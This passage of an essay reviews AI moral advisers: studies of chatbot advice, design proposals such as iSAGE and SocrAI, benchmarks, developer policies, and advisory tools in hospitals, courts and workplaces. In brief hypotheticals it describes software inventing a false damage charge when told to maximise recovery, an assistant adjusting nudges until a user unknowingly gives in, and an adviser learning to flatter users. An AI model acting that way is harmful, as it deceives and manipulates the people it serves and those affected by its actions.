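- Another also recommended the party, but because turning up would be good for the user's reputation. It shared only the decision.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself. It shared only the values.

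When asked which chatbot they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it starts from something they care about. An adviser that offered such alternatives would suit the enhancement-only view well, because it would give users a reason to reconsider without asking them to adopt anyone else's values.

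A less flattering possibility is that participants ignored the reasons and picked a chatbot that recommended what they themselves would do. The researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire, which may have been wrong for some decisions. If it was wrong in 40% of cases, the third chatbot would get all of those choices, because only it recommended that option. The other two would share the remaining 60%, or about 30% each. The actual results were almost exactly the same. To rule this explanation out, the researchers would have to ask people what they would do before showing them the replies. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

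In the later part of the study, participants considered six new tasks, including answering an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job applicants, and said which of the three chatbots, if any, they would use. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Because the tasks were the same, the difference reflects how much control people were willing to give up. In a separate set of tasks, where the chatbot would draft a reply to a friend for them to check, they refused in 27% of cases. People whose questionnaires showed stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

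So people distinguish between taking advice and delegating, as the enhancement-only view says they should. But even for delegation, they accepted one of the chatbots in 62% of cases, and they were almost as willing to let it act in matters that affected other people as in their own. The tasks were hypothetical, and someone who would let a chatbot reject an imaginary applicant might hesitate over a real one. People may also delegate more in practice, since someone with 200 real applications to read has a stronger motive to do so than a survey volunteer.

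### Getting a machine to cheat

Delegating a task can also affect how much dishonesty people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct a machine to do tasks where they could gain by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could get the machine to cheat without having to tell it exactly what to do.

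An example shows why this might be so. A landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit. If he has to tell his software to charge her for a stain that isn't there, he must put the lie into words. But if he can set it to "recover as much as possible", it may invent the same stain, and he can tell himself he asked only for efficiency. Delegating makes it easier for him to do wrong even though he knows what he ought to do, so this is not one of Danaher's tragic choices.

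This is some of the most direct evidence for the enhancement-only view's objection to delegation, though it concerns people who give orders to a machine rather than ask it for advice. An adviser that lets users set their own values may present a similar temptation. Someone who wanted to contest his sister's inheritance could keep lowering the weight he gives to family and raising the weight he gives to legality until Savulescu and Maslen's system recommended going to court. He would never have to say he was willing to cheat her, and he could quote the recommendation to her afterwards.

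The finding also suggests a remedy short of banning delegation. Before acting, the software could state plainly what it was about to do and who would lose by it, then wait for the user to confirm. The landlord would then have to approve the sentence about the stain. Some landlords would approve it anyway, or stop reading such statements after the first few.

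## How advisers are designed to improve reasoning rather than give verdicts

Making the landlord confirm what his software is about to do is a small design change. Philosophers have proposed larger ones, which differ mainly in how much of a moral decision they leave to the user. One case can illustrate the differences. Grace works in a warehouse office, and her manager has asked her to confirm by five o'clock that a colleague, Daniel, worked twelve hours of overtime last month. She believes he worked about four. Daniel is a friend, his wife is ill, and he is behind on the rent.

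### Systems that decide for the user

Lara and his co-author Jan Deckers use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for systems that leave the user nothing to decide. Designers choose a moral theory and build it into the software, which collects the facts of a case and works out what ought to happen. People then follow its conclusion, either because a device such as a brain implant directs them or because the authorities punish anyone who deviates. In Grace's workplace, the system might compare Daniel's claim with the warehouse door records and cut his pay without Grace ever seeing a form.

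Supporters point out that people get tired, contradict themselves and favour their own side, as Grace is tempted to do. Gips suggested that machines without these faults could correct or override human decisions. Dietrich wanted ethical robots to replace human beings altogether.

The obvious difficulty is choosing the moral theory. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked more than two million people around the world what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash, the answers varied considerably between cultures. If designers built several systems and let people pick one, Grace's employer and Daniel's union might each obey a different system, and neither would have reasons to offer the other.

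Such a system would also be hard to correct. If British designers had built one in 1750 from the respectable opinions of the day, it would have raised few objections to the slave trade. To update it, engineers would need people who were still arguing about morality to tell them what to change. *AI Moral Enhancement* similarly argues that proposals for using AI in this area typically ignore that people are already improving morally by discussing moral questions with one another, with the help of information technology.

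Nudges leave the user a little more freedom to choose. A nudge keeps every option open but presents them in a way that makes people more likely to choose a particular one, as when a cafeteria puts apples where everyone will see them. Borenstein and Arkin have described companion robots that would nudge people towards acting in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Grace's robot might shake its head when she picked up the pen. She could still sign, but Lara objects that such nudges bypass the user's reasoning. An assistant that learned from Grace's past behaviour could keep adjusting its methods until she gave in, and she would probably not notice.

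Lara has no such objection to a later proposal by Klincewicz for robots that prompt people to use ancient Stoic exercises. Such a robot might ask Grace which parts of Daniel's trouble she can control. The question would nudge her to think more calmly without favouring either answer.

### The ideal-observer adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu based their adviser on a theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth thought that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It has no stake in the outcome, no emotions to distort its view, and it judges like cases alike. In other respects it is an ordinary person. No human being fits the description, so Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software that would come closer. Grace's version would work like this:

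1. Grace tells the system what matters to her. It can ask what she would think right in various situations and work out her principles from the answers, or she can choose a version that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.
2. The system gathers the facts that her values make relevant. If she cares about consequences, it might estimate how likely Daniel is to lose his job.
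3. It rules out any option that breaks a few basic rules, or "moral filters", which a panel of experts has set.
4. It ranks the remaining options and marks the best fit.

The software could also monitor her body. Giubilini and Savulescu mention research linking low blood glucose to aggression in couples, and suggest that a warning might persuade someone to postpone an argument.

Like Firth's observer, the adviser favours nobody, unless its user tells it to. If Grace enters loyalty to friends as her highest value, it may well advise her to sign. This leads to the main objection to the design, which is that it will work just as well for someone whose values are selfish or cruel. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that this is why the adviser needs the filters. They do not think designers have to settle whether morality is objective before adding filters, because liberal societies already enforce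 some basic rules, such as the protection of life, on people who reject them.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that the filters would work. A rule against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and a rule against all violence could block someone who needs to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such exceptions to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. In Grace's case, for example, the filters are supposed to stop the adviser from recommending theft, but it is not obvious whether helping a friend get eight hours' pay he hasn't earned counts as theft. Someone has to interpret the rule, and if the software does, it is no longer just applying Grace's values.

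### Objections from moral psychology

Liu and colleagues object more fundamentally that people do not have a fixed set of values to enter into the adviser. They cite evidence that people work out what they value in response to their surroundings and the options in front of them. The same person may judge the same harm differently depending on whether someone caused it by acting or by failing to act, or whether there was physical contact. Values also change with experience. Someone who filled in the questionnaire and then watched the video of George Floyd's murder might care far more about racial equality than the adviser's records showed.

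Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that some of this variation is a mistake by the user's own standards. If Grace would sign the form before lunch but not after it, she presumably wouldn't consider lunch morally relevant, and an adviser would help her by reminding her what she thinks on calmer days. Giubilini and Savulescu also allow the software to ask which criteria she wants to use in a given case, so it doesn't have to rely on old answers. But the adviser would still have difficulty telling a lapse from a change of mind. If Grace has always put rules first and now wants to make an exception for Daniel, she may be giving in to pressure or may have learned something about friendship.

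Liu and colleagues also predict that people will accept the adviser's recommendations when they like them and reject them when they don't. They compare the user to a young man in an essay by Jean-Paul Sartre who cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest, he has already partly chosen the answer, because he knows what sort of advice that priest gives. Grace could pick whichever version of the adviser was likely to let her sign. If the software also learned from her reactions, it would gradually stop suggesting anything she disliked, and Liu and colleagues think it could end up only encouraging her to do what she already wanted.

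The experiments on moral advice only partly support this prediction. Wolff's participants mostly kept their first choice when the advice opposed it, but Krügel and colleagues' participants often accepted ChatGPT's advice to push the man off the bridge. People may be easiest to persuade before they have committed themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that an unwelcome recommendation will make users reconsider their principles, but nothing in the design ensures this, since Grace can close the app.

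Liu and colleagues think a narrower adviser for hospital doctors would be more realistic. Medical ethics already has four widely taught principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), as well as trained ethicists and large collections of records. But they note that IBM shelved Watson, the medical system Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as a promising example. Watson had made some unsafe cancer treatment recommendations. It also ranked treatments only by how long patients survived free of disease, which is little help to a patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid another round of chemotherapy.

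### Inferring values from a person's records

Giubilini and Savulescu, with three co-authors, have since accepted that a static list of values is a weakness. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), which would infer a user's values instead of asking for them. The user would choose personal material, such as diaries, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. Engineers would then fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on this narrower material. The user could also connect the system to a calendar, email, bank records or a fitness tracker to keep it up to date.

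When the user asks for advice, iSAGE describes the sort of person who made the choices in the records. It might tell Grace that such a person puts loyalty and kindness above following rules, and so would probably sign. It also gives its reasons and how confident it is. Users can reject the description, and Giubilini and colleagues think that users who do so may still learn about themselves by working out why it seems wrong.

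Giubilini and colleagues illustrate how iSAGE would work with the example of Alex, who cares about her family and used to ring her parents every week before she took a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that her visits are becoming less frequent, points out that she is not living up to her values, and suggests arranging video calls before her next trips. It can also report that family has become less important to her than career over the past year.

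These two messages are hard to combine. If Alex still values her family as much as ever, the missed visits show that she is failing to act on her values. If family now matters less to her, she may be acting on them. Her calendar could support either reading. The best defence of iSAGE is that it can present both readings to Alex and ask which is right, instead of choosing one itself. But then the important part of the process is the question, which a perceptive relative could ask without access to Alex's bank account.

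iSAGE's output is also a prediction, and a prediction that Grace will sign gives her no reason to sign. If she has covered for friends before and regrets it, her records describe choices she doesn't want to repeat. Giubilini and colleagues mention the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies, and add that an unflattering account of their behavior might discourage people. For example, someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist might give up the cause after learning how often she has fallen short.

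Nobody has tested iSAGE. Giubilini and colleagues rely on related evidence, such as a study by Dong and colleagues in which language models judged people's preferences from personal profiles with over 80% accuracy when the models reported high confidence. That result is encouraging, but it concerns preferences, which can differ from moral beliefs. A person who always orders steak may still believe that eating it is wrong. The user's records would also be extremely sensitive, so Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own computer.

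### The Socratic adviser

Lara and Deckers wanted an adviser that would start without anyone's values, whether the designer's or the user's. Lara calls his expanded version SocrAI. The user begins by proposing an answer to the moral question. The system examines the answer and responds with questions, and the user defends or revises it until satisfied. SocrAI would look for several kinds of weakness:

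- a factual claim that the evidence contradicts
- an important word that the user has left vague or used in two senses
- a fallacy, or a conflict with something else the user believes
- an objection from one of the main ethical theories that the user has not considered
- tiredness, hunger, noise or anything else that might impair the user's judgement

Lara also proposes using virtual reality to help users imagine other people's experience. Grace could put on a headset and spend a few minutes in the position of another worker whose overtime claim was honest. Lara wants this to show her how that worker sees things without making her feel sorry for him, because he thinks an adviser that influenced her emotions would no longer be neutral. For the same reason, he would not give SocrAI a human or animal form or let it imitate the user's moods. This would rule out the warm, encouraging manner of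 many commercial chatbots.

In 2021 Lara thought the technology for Socratic conversations was still slow and clumsy. He hoped to adapt systems such as IBM's Project Debater, which argued with people in public debates, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Today a user can have a passable Socratic conversation by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask questions and withhold its opinion. Lara already preferred the machine to a human teacher because it could search more information and was available at any hour, and this progress strengthens his case.

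### One question, two conversations

Suppose Grace first asks an adviser that gives verdicts whether she should sign. "No," it replies. "You would be stating something you know is false, and your other colleagues only get paid for the hours they work. Ring Daniel before five and tell him to correct the claim. If he refuses, give your manager the right figure." Grace asks whether Daniel's wife's illness makes a difference. It answers that the illness is a good reason to help him ask for an advance on his wages, but not to lie for him. After two minutes with the adviser, she rings Daniel.

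Now suppose she asks a Socratic adviser. It asks what she is inclined to do, and she says she will sign, because Daniel needs the money more than the company does. "Would you sign for someone you disliked, if he needed it just as much?" Probably not, she admits. "Then is it his need that persuades you, or your friendship?" She thinks it is both. The adviser asks what would happen to them both if somebody checked the door records, a possibility she had not considered. It then asks how she knows that he worked only four hours. She realises she is going by the evenings when she was there, and that he may have stayed late on others. At twenty to five she decides to ring him before doing anything else.

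Grace makes the same telephone call in both versions, but she loses different things. With the verdict, she loses:

- practice in working out what to do when no adviser is available
- the discovery that she was favouring a friend, which might have been useful next time
- the chance to notice that Daniel's claim may be honest, because the adviser took her account of the facts for granted

With the Socratic conversation, she loses:

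- most of the time she had left
- a plain statement that signing would be a lie, without which she might have answered every question and signed anyway
- a second opinion to weigh against her own
- a clear view of what the adviser was doing, since its question about the door records gave her a selfish reason not to sign, and she couldn't argue with an opinion it had never expressed

The third loss under the verdict can be avoided, since a good adviser would check the facts before answering, as a good solicitor does. The lack of a plain statement is harder to remedy in the Socratic design, which is meant to withhold one. A mixed design could ask Grace for her own answer, question it, and then give a verdict with reasons if she still wanted one. She would get the practice and the second opinion, but she wouldn't save time.

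### Can questions be neutral?

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design to designs that apply the user's values, although they recognise that a pointed question can steer a user as firmly as an instruction. One of the sample questions they quote from Lara and Deckers, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", contains a verdict on the user's reasoning. The verdict may be correct, but a user who assumes that the adviser has no opinions will be less prepared to challenge it.

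Lara answers that users could pause the conversation at any point and ask where the system got its information and how authoritative the source was. This would help users assess factual claims more than the adviser's choice of questions, since they couldn't learn from a source why the adviser asked Grace about the door records and not about Daniel's wife.

Developers could measure that kind of steering by giving the adviser 100 dilemmas twice, once with a user who leans one way and once with a user who leans the other. If the adviser raised an average of five objections to leaving a marriage and only two to staying in one, it would be pushing people to stay. A difference would not always be a fault, because some positions deserve more objections. But publishing the figures would let users allow for the adviser's leanings, much as Sartre's young man could allow for the priest's.

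Giubilini and colleagues think even Lara's standards of good reasoning are not quite neutral. An adviser that looks for logical rigour may favour the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, and give too little weight to emotion. If Grace said only that she could not bear to betray Daniel, SocrAI would presumably ask for an argument, though some philosophers would say she had already given her reason.

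Another objection is that an adviser with no values of its own cannot tell whether its users are improving, and might only make them better at defending what they already think. Lara replies that many widely held moral positions would fail tests of consistency, conceptual clarity and factual accuracy. That is plausible for much ordinary prejudice, which often depends on false beliefs, but less so for a well-informed egoist who admits that he cares only about himself and expects everyone else to do the same. SocrAI could question him at length without finding a contradiction. Lara accepts that several incompatible moral outlooks may pass his tests, and regards this as part of respecting people's autonomy.

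He is probably too optimistic about letting SocrAI learn from experience. He thinks this would be safe because the system only seeks better arguments and never recommends an action. But the system needs some measure of success to learn from. It could learn to wear users down if success means that they admit mistakes, or to flatter them if success means that they enjoy the conversation.

Enjoyment matters because nobody has to use an adviser. In Plato's early dialogues, the people Socrates questions often become hostile. Lara prefers the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas. Lara hopes that users will be more patient with a machine that has no doctrine to promote, but concedes that it will mainly attract people who already want to examine their lives. It may therefore be least likely to reach the people who most need questioning.

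### Advisers that organise the decision

Constantinescu and colleagues proposed an adviser in 2022 that takes less patience to use. It sets out the context of a decision and leaves the user to weigh the considerations. Grace would get a page listing the people her signature affects, the firm's rules on false claims, the help available to staff in difficulty, and what different ethical frameworks imply about signing.

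This leaves the whole judgement to Grace, but she can judge only what the adviser presents. If it left out the firm's hardship fund, she might think she had to choose between lying and abandoning her friend. A Socratic adviser could also omit the fund, though its questions might lead her to think of it. The simplest remedy is to have the adviser end by asking her what is missing. To answer, Grace would need to know something about the subject already, because people rarely notice the absence of something they have never heard of.

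### What developers have built and tested

Teachers were using software to improve moral reasoning long before language models. One interactive program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and asked his doctors to stop their painful treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and the people treating him. Without ever giving an answer itself, the program periodically prompted students to say whether the doctors should grant his request, then showed them material that might change their minds.

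Some programs were designed to give verdicts. JEREMY, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, did so by applying his utilitarian theory. An app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University falls between giving verdicts and improving reasoning, because the user does most of the thinking but still receives a recommendation. The user rates how an option would affect people in terms of utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and decides how much each should count. The app then calculates a score and advises whether to reconsider.

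More recent work uses language models. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) takes a "multi-agent" approach, in which several models share the task of advising. It treats advisers as support for human deliberation and discusses requirements including sensitivity to moral reasons, a transparent procedure and the ability to adapt to context. Using several models could make disagreement visible. If one model's answer was that Grace should protect her friend and another's was that she should tell the truth, she would at least see that the question had two sides. But models with similar training might all leave out the same consideration.

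Researchers have also begun to test how well models reason about moral problems, not just whether they reach the accepted answer. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for language models as moral assistants. The openly available models tested varied considerably in performance and were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which means inferring what would best explain the details of a case. An adviser needs this skill to work out which principle explains a user's reaction.

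*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think a good response should include or avoid, for a total of more than 23,000 points. A model earns credit for identifying what matters and weighing it, among other things. Chiu and colleagues found that performance on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict performance on theirs, so developers cannot assume that a model that excels at mathematics will also be good at moral reasoning.

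Some of the points are for practical recommendations, so a Socratic adviser that deliberately gave none would lose marks for doing what its designers intended. The benchmark is therefore better suited to advisers that give verdicts with reasons. Neither benchmark measures whether the people who use these models reason better as a result. A model could list every consideration in Grace's case, for example, and she could still skip to the last line. Richter cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's remark that it is easier to act as if one were more intelligent, with the help of AI, than to become more intelligent.

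### What developers tell their chatbots to do

Most people who ask AI for moral advice use a general chatbot, so its developer's rules affect them more than any philosopher's design. OpenAI's August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* gives the example of someone who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. It says ChatGPT should help the person think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI said it would soon introduce this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions.

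OpenAI's rule is close to the enhancement-only view, but it applies where the deskilling argument is weakest, since few people end relationships often enough to get much practice. The rule makes more sense as a response to the chatbot's limited information. The chatbot has only the user's side of the story, and the user will have to live with the result.

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to describe the significant views fairly when people disagree about values. On moral questions with a clear answer, the models should be willing to give it plainly, for example that genocide and slavery are wrong. Hardly anyone needs to ask about such cases, and the rules withhold verdicts on many of the questions people do need to ask.

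Anthropic takes another approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under this constitution, whether relying on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can simply write code for someone who does not want to learn programming. The constitution encourages independent thinking and asks Claude not to volunteer opinions by default on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ. It also accepts that people can reasonably trust a source they have not checked, as they trust a good encyclopaedia, provided the source is reliable and they would stop trusting it if it were not.

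Grace could get different treatment under these rules. If ChatGPT classed her question as a high-stakes personal decision, she would get something like the Socratic conversation whether she wanted it or not. Under Anthropic's rule, the response would depend on what kind of help she would later be glad to have had. With an hour left to return a form, she might reasonably want an answer. The same rule is harder to apply to Adam at his father's bedside. He may beg for a verdict tonight but wish a year later that he had made the decision himself, and a chatbot that has talked with him for ten minutes has little basis for predicting whether he will.

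## When advice in hospitals, courts and workplaces becomes a decision

Adam can put his phone away and think again in the morning, whatever a chatbot tells him. Doctors, judges and managers who get advice from software at work usually make the final decision too, at least formally. But other people set their working conditions, such as how many cases they have to handle and what happens to them when they disagree with the software. Those conditions can turn the software's advice into the decision, even though nobody chose to delegate it.

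### How it happens

Suppose a delivery company's software reads timecards and flags employees who seem to have an attendance problem. Priya, a manager, has to confirm or reject each flag before the company disciplines anyone. She receives 120 flags a week and has three hours to review them, or 90 seconds each. Reading an employee's file and calling the supervisor takes about 15 minutes, so checking every flag properly would take 30 hours. The "confirm" button is already selected on her screen. She has to write a justification for each flag she rejects, and her boss will ask her about it.

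Priya has little time, many cases, a default answer and a penalty for departing from it. The penalty would affect even a very conscientious manager. If Priya's boss criticises her for rejecting flags that turn out to be right, but never hears about the ones she wrongly confirms, she has a reason to confirm a flag she thinks is probably mistaken. The company can still truthfully say that the software only advises and that a person approves every decision.

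The volunteers who followed ChatGPT's advice about the bridge were under none of these pressures. Trained staff who deal with real people may be harder to sway, but a signature at the end of the process doesn't guarantee that somebody has thought about the case.

### When the human step is real

Four questions help to establish whether someone like Priya is really deciding:

- **Time:** can she examine each case for as long as it reasonably needs?
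- **Information:** can she see the evidence behind the output, and find out what the system did not take into account?
- **Authority to refuse:** can she reject the output without asking permission or suffering for it?
- **Record of refusals:** does the company keep track of how often reviewers refuse, why, and how those cases turned out?

Reviewers with enough time, information and authority can reject a recommendation, and records of their decisions show whether they do. Wisconsin's corrections department, as quoted in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), expected its staff to disagree with a computed risk score in about 10% of cases. If a reviewer disagreed at that rate, independently in each case, the chance that she would accept 50 scores in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Accepting 50 in a row would therefore be a good reason to look at how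 she was working.

Rarely rejecting a flag would not prove that Priya had stopped thinking, because the software might be very accurate or the cases unusually easy. The company could check by asking a second manager to judge 30 of the same cases without seeing the flags. Frequent rejections would not prove good judgement either, since she might be rejecting flags mainly in her friends' cases. The record therefore needs to include her reasons.

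### An ethics adviser for hospitals

METHAD, a prototype that advises whether to give or continue a treatment, is the system in this section closest to an artificial moral adviser. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Hospital staff enter 20 facts about a case, including how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life, whether the patient is able to decide, and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes. METHAD combines these in a small network with 54 weighted connections, which also represents the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. It then produces a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

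A program learned the weights from examples. It started with random sets of weights, kept those that best reproduced the accepted answers to a collection of cases, and repeatedly combined and altered them. There were only 69 original cases, mostly with answers from textbooks. Where a textbook gave no answer, the team's own ethicists entered what they thought an ethics committee would decide. The standard was therefore expert opinion, as in the benchmarks for language models. On cases it had not trained on, METHAD matched the accepted answers 75% of the time, rising to 92% when a patient was refusing treatment and falling to 60% when someone wanted treatment that was likely to be futile.

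At first METHAD tended to recommend treating competent patients against their will, as in the textbook example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Meier and colleagues corrected this by adding more cases in which the patient's autonomy was decisive. They could see the mistake only because most ethicists agree about such patients.

How a hospital displayed the number would also matter. When Meier and colleagues tested the system, they counted 0.5 or more as approval, so 0.51 counted and 0.49 did not, although the two are practically the same. They chose to report a number partly so that staff could recognise borderline cases. A hospital that replaced it with the word "treat" or "stop" would hide those cases, and a hurried doctor would be less likely to notice that she should think harder.

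METHAD would also leave out half of Adam's dilemma. Meier and colleagues omitted justice, one of the four usual principles of medical ethics, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute care fairly. The system's advice would therefore depend on what treatment would do for Zack and what he would have wanted, but not on the three people who need his organs.

Meier and colleagues did not intend anyone to use METHAD unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and suggested using it to train students or give relatives informal guidance. They also thought such systems might one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as emergencies that require more moral decisions than people can make. In those emergencies, a reviewer would have no time to check the system's advice. They also often arise because there are too few beds or ventilators, and METHAD cannot answer the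 question of justice about who should get them.

Philosophers have written about these tools much more than anyone has tested them. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a 2023 systematic review, analysed 44 publications and found only one based on empirical research.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient cannot decide, a relative is normally supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no written instructions and relatives often guess wrong. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) reports that relatives misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they do no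 better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that figure if there are only two options, because random guesses would then be wrong about half the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, although *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what a patient would want. Critics objected that Zack's choice should reflect his own values, not those of people who share those characteristics.

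Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version, the P4. Like iSAGE, it would be a language model fine-tuned on a person's own writings and records. When they published in April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested a full prototype. They report that another team, which included two critics of the proposal, used somewhat different methods to build a similar system that averaged 70.6% accuracy. If relatives are right two thirds of the time, such a system would be right for about 39 more patients in every 1,000. That improvement would be useful if real, but the two figures come from different studies, and small differences in the questions could explain the gap.

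The accuracy figures also come from people who, unlike Zack, can still answer. Researchers describe an imaginary illness to competent volunteers, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer he would have given before. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so an accurate account of what Zack wanted five years ago could mislead his doctors now.

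In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if Zack's records include his statements about the kind of treatment he would want, because his family and doctors could read them themselves, with the dates and context that training removes. Marchegiani also argues that if the records contain nothing relevant, the predictor is unhelpful, because it will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, possibly in something close to Zack's own voice. Marchegiani instead proposes software that searches a patient's records and shows relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and those against a treatment. The next of kin and the clinicians would then decide.

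The dilemma is too simple. Zack may have written 200 short remarks about independence, pain and old age, none of which settles anything, and a model might find a pattern in them that a tired son would miss. Software that retrieves passages can also steer Adam by what it selects. But Adam could see that a retrieved remark was a joke or dated from 1998, whereas a bare prediction of "82% likely to refuse" would give him no evidence to question. Marchegiani's proposal seems better for that reason, at least until someone shows that the pattern-finding works.

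Preference predictors are a problem for the enhancement-only view. "Zack would refuse this treatment" is a factual claim, but if Adam's duty is to choose what Zack would have chosen, it almost completely determines what Adam should do. A rule that allowed factual outputs and banned verdicts would allow this prediction, even if the hospital's policy was to act on any prediction above 80% unless someone objected within the hour. Supporters of the view therefore have to consider how the hospital uses the output.

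On that basis, the view would forbid the hospital's policy and allow the retrieved passages. It could also allow a prediction as one piece of evidence among several, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* recommends. California has drawn a similar line for medicine in general with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

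If the predictors turn out to be clearly better than relatives, this restriction will cause some patients to receive treatment they would have refused, or miss treatment they would have wanted. Relatives may also suffer, because feeling solely responsible for such a choice is stressful, as Earp and colleagues note.

### Risk scores in court

Courts have used predictions about people for longer than hospitals have. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with groups of past offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness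 of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the developer's secrecy prevented him from checking the scores, that scores based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent, but it set conditions for future cases:

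- Judges may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision.
- They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe.
- They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
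- The report must warn them, among other things, that the developer keeps the weighting secret, that nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may overrate the risk that minority offenders pose.

Chief Justice Roggensack put the rule more simply in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

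A score can meet these sensible conditions and still decide a case. A judge might be evenly divided about a young man whose record favours prison but whose new job and small daughter favour probation. If she reads that he is high-risk and chooses prison, she can honestly cite his record as an independent reason, even though she would have chosen probation without the score. There is also little difference between assessing whether defendants are safe in the community and deciding whether to imprison them, since judges usually imprison those they consider unsafe.

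In Loomis's case, the judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people often misjudge how much advice has influenced them. A better safeguard would be for judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the score, as Wolff's results suggested for Adam. Any change would then be visible, and the judge could explain it.

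On the four questions, a sentencing judge has ample authority to refuse the advice and usually has some time. She mainly lacks information. Even after reading the warning that a tool may overrate some defendants, she doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or as a 4. Written reasons in each case also don't provide a record of how often judges across the state depart from the scores.

The enhancement-only view would permit roughly what the Chief Justice permitted. It would forbid software that recommended a sentence, or a scheme that made probation the default for low-risk offenders unless a judge objected. This might harm defendants whom a cautious judge sends to prison although they would never have offended again. A court could reduce that harm by allowing the default only when it favours the defendant, but then some of those released would commit crimes against new victims.

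### Dismissals at work

Priya's company would have to be more careful in California. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that, from July 1, 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that this reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

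The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example very close to Priya's work. Software flags an employee as chronically absent, but her file shows she was on protected leave. The employer may not use that flag to dismiss her. This protection seems to be needed. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions complaints by Meta employees that biased tools used in redundancies had disproportionately selected people who took medical leave. It also cites a report that one in four managers use AI often or all the time to help decide whom to cut.

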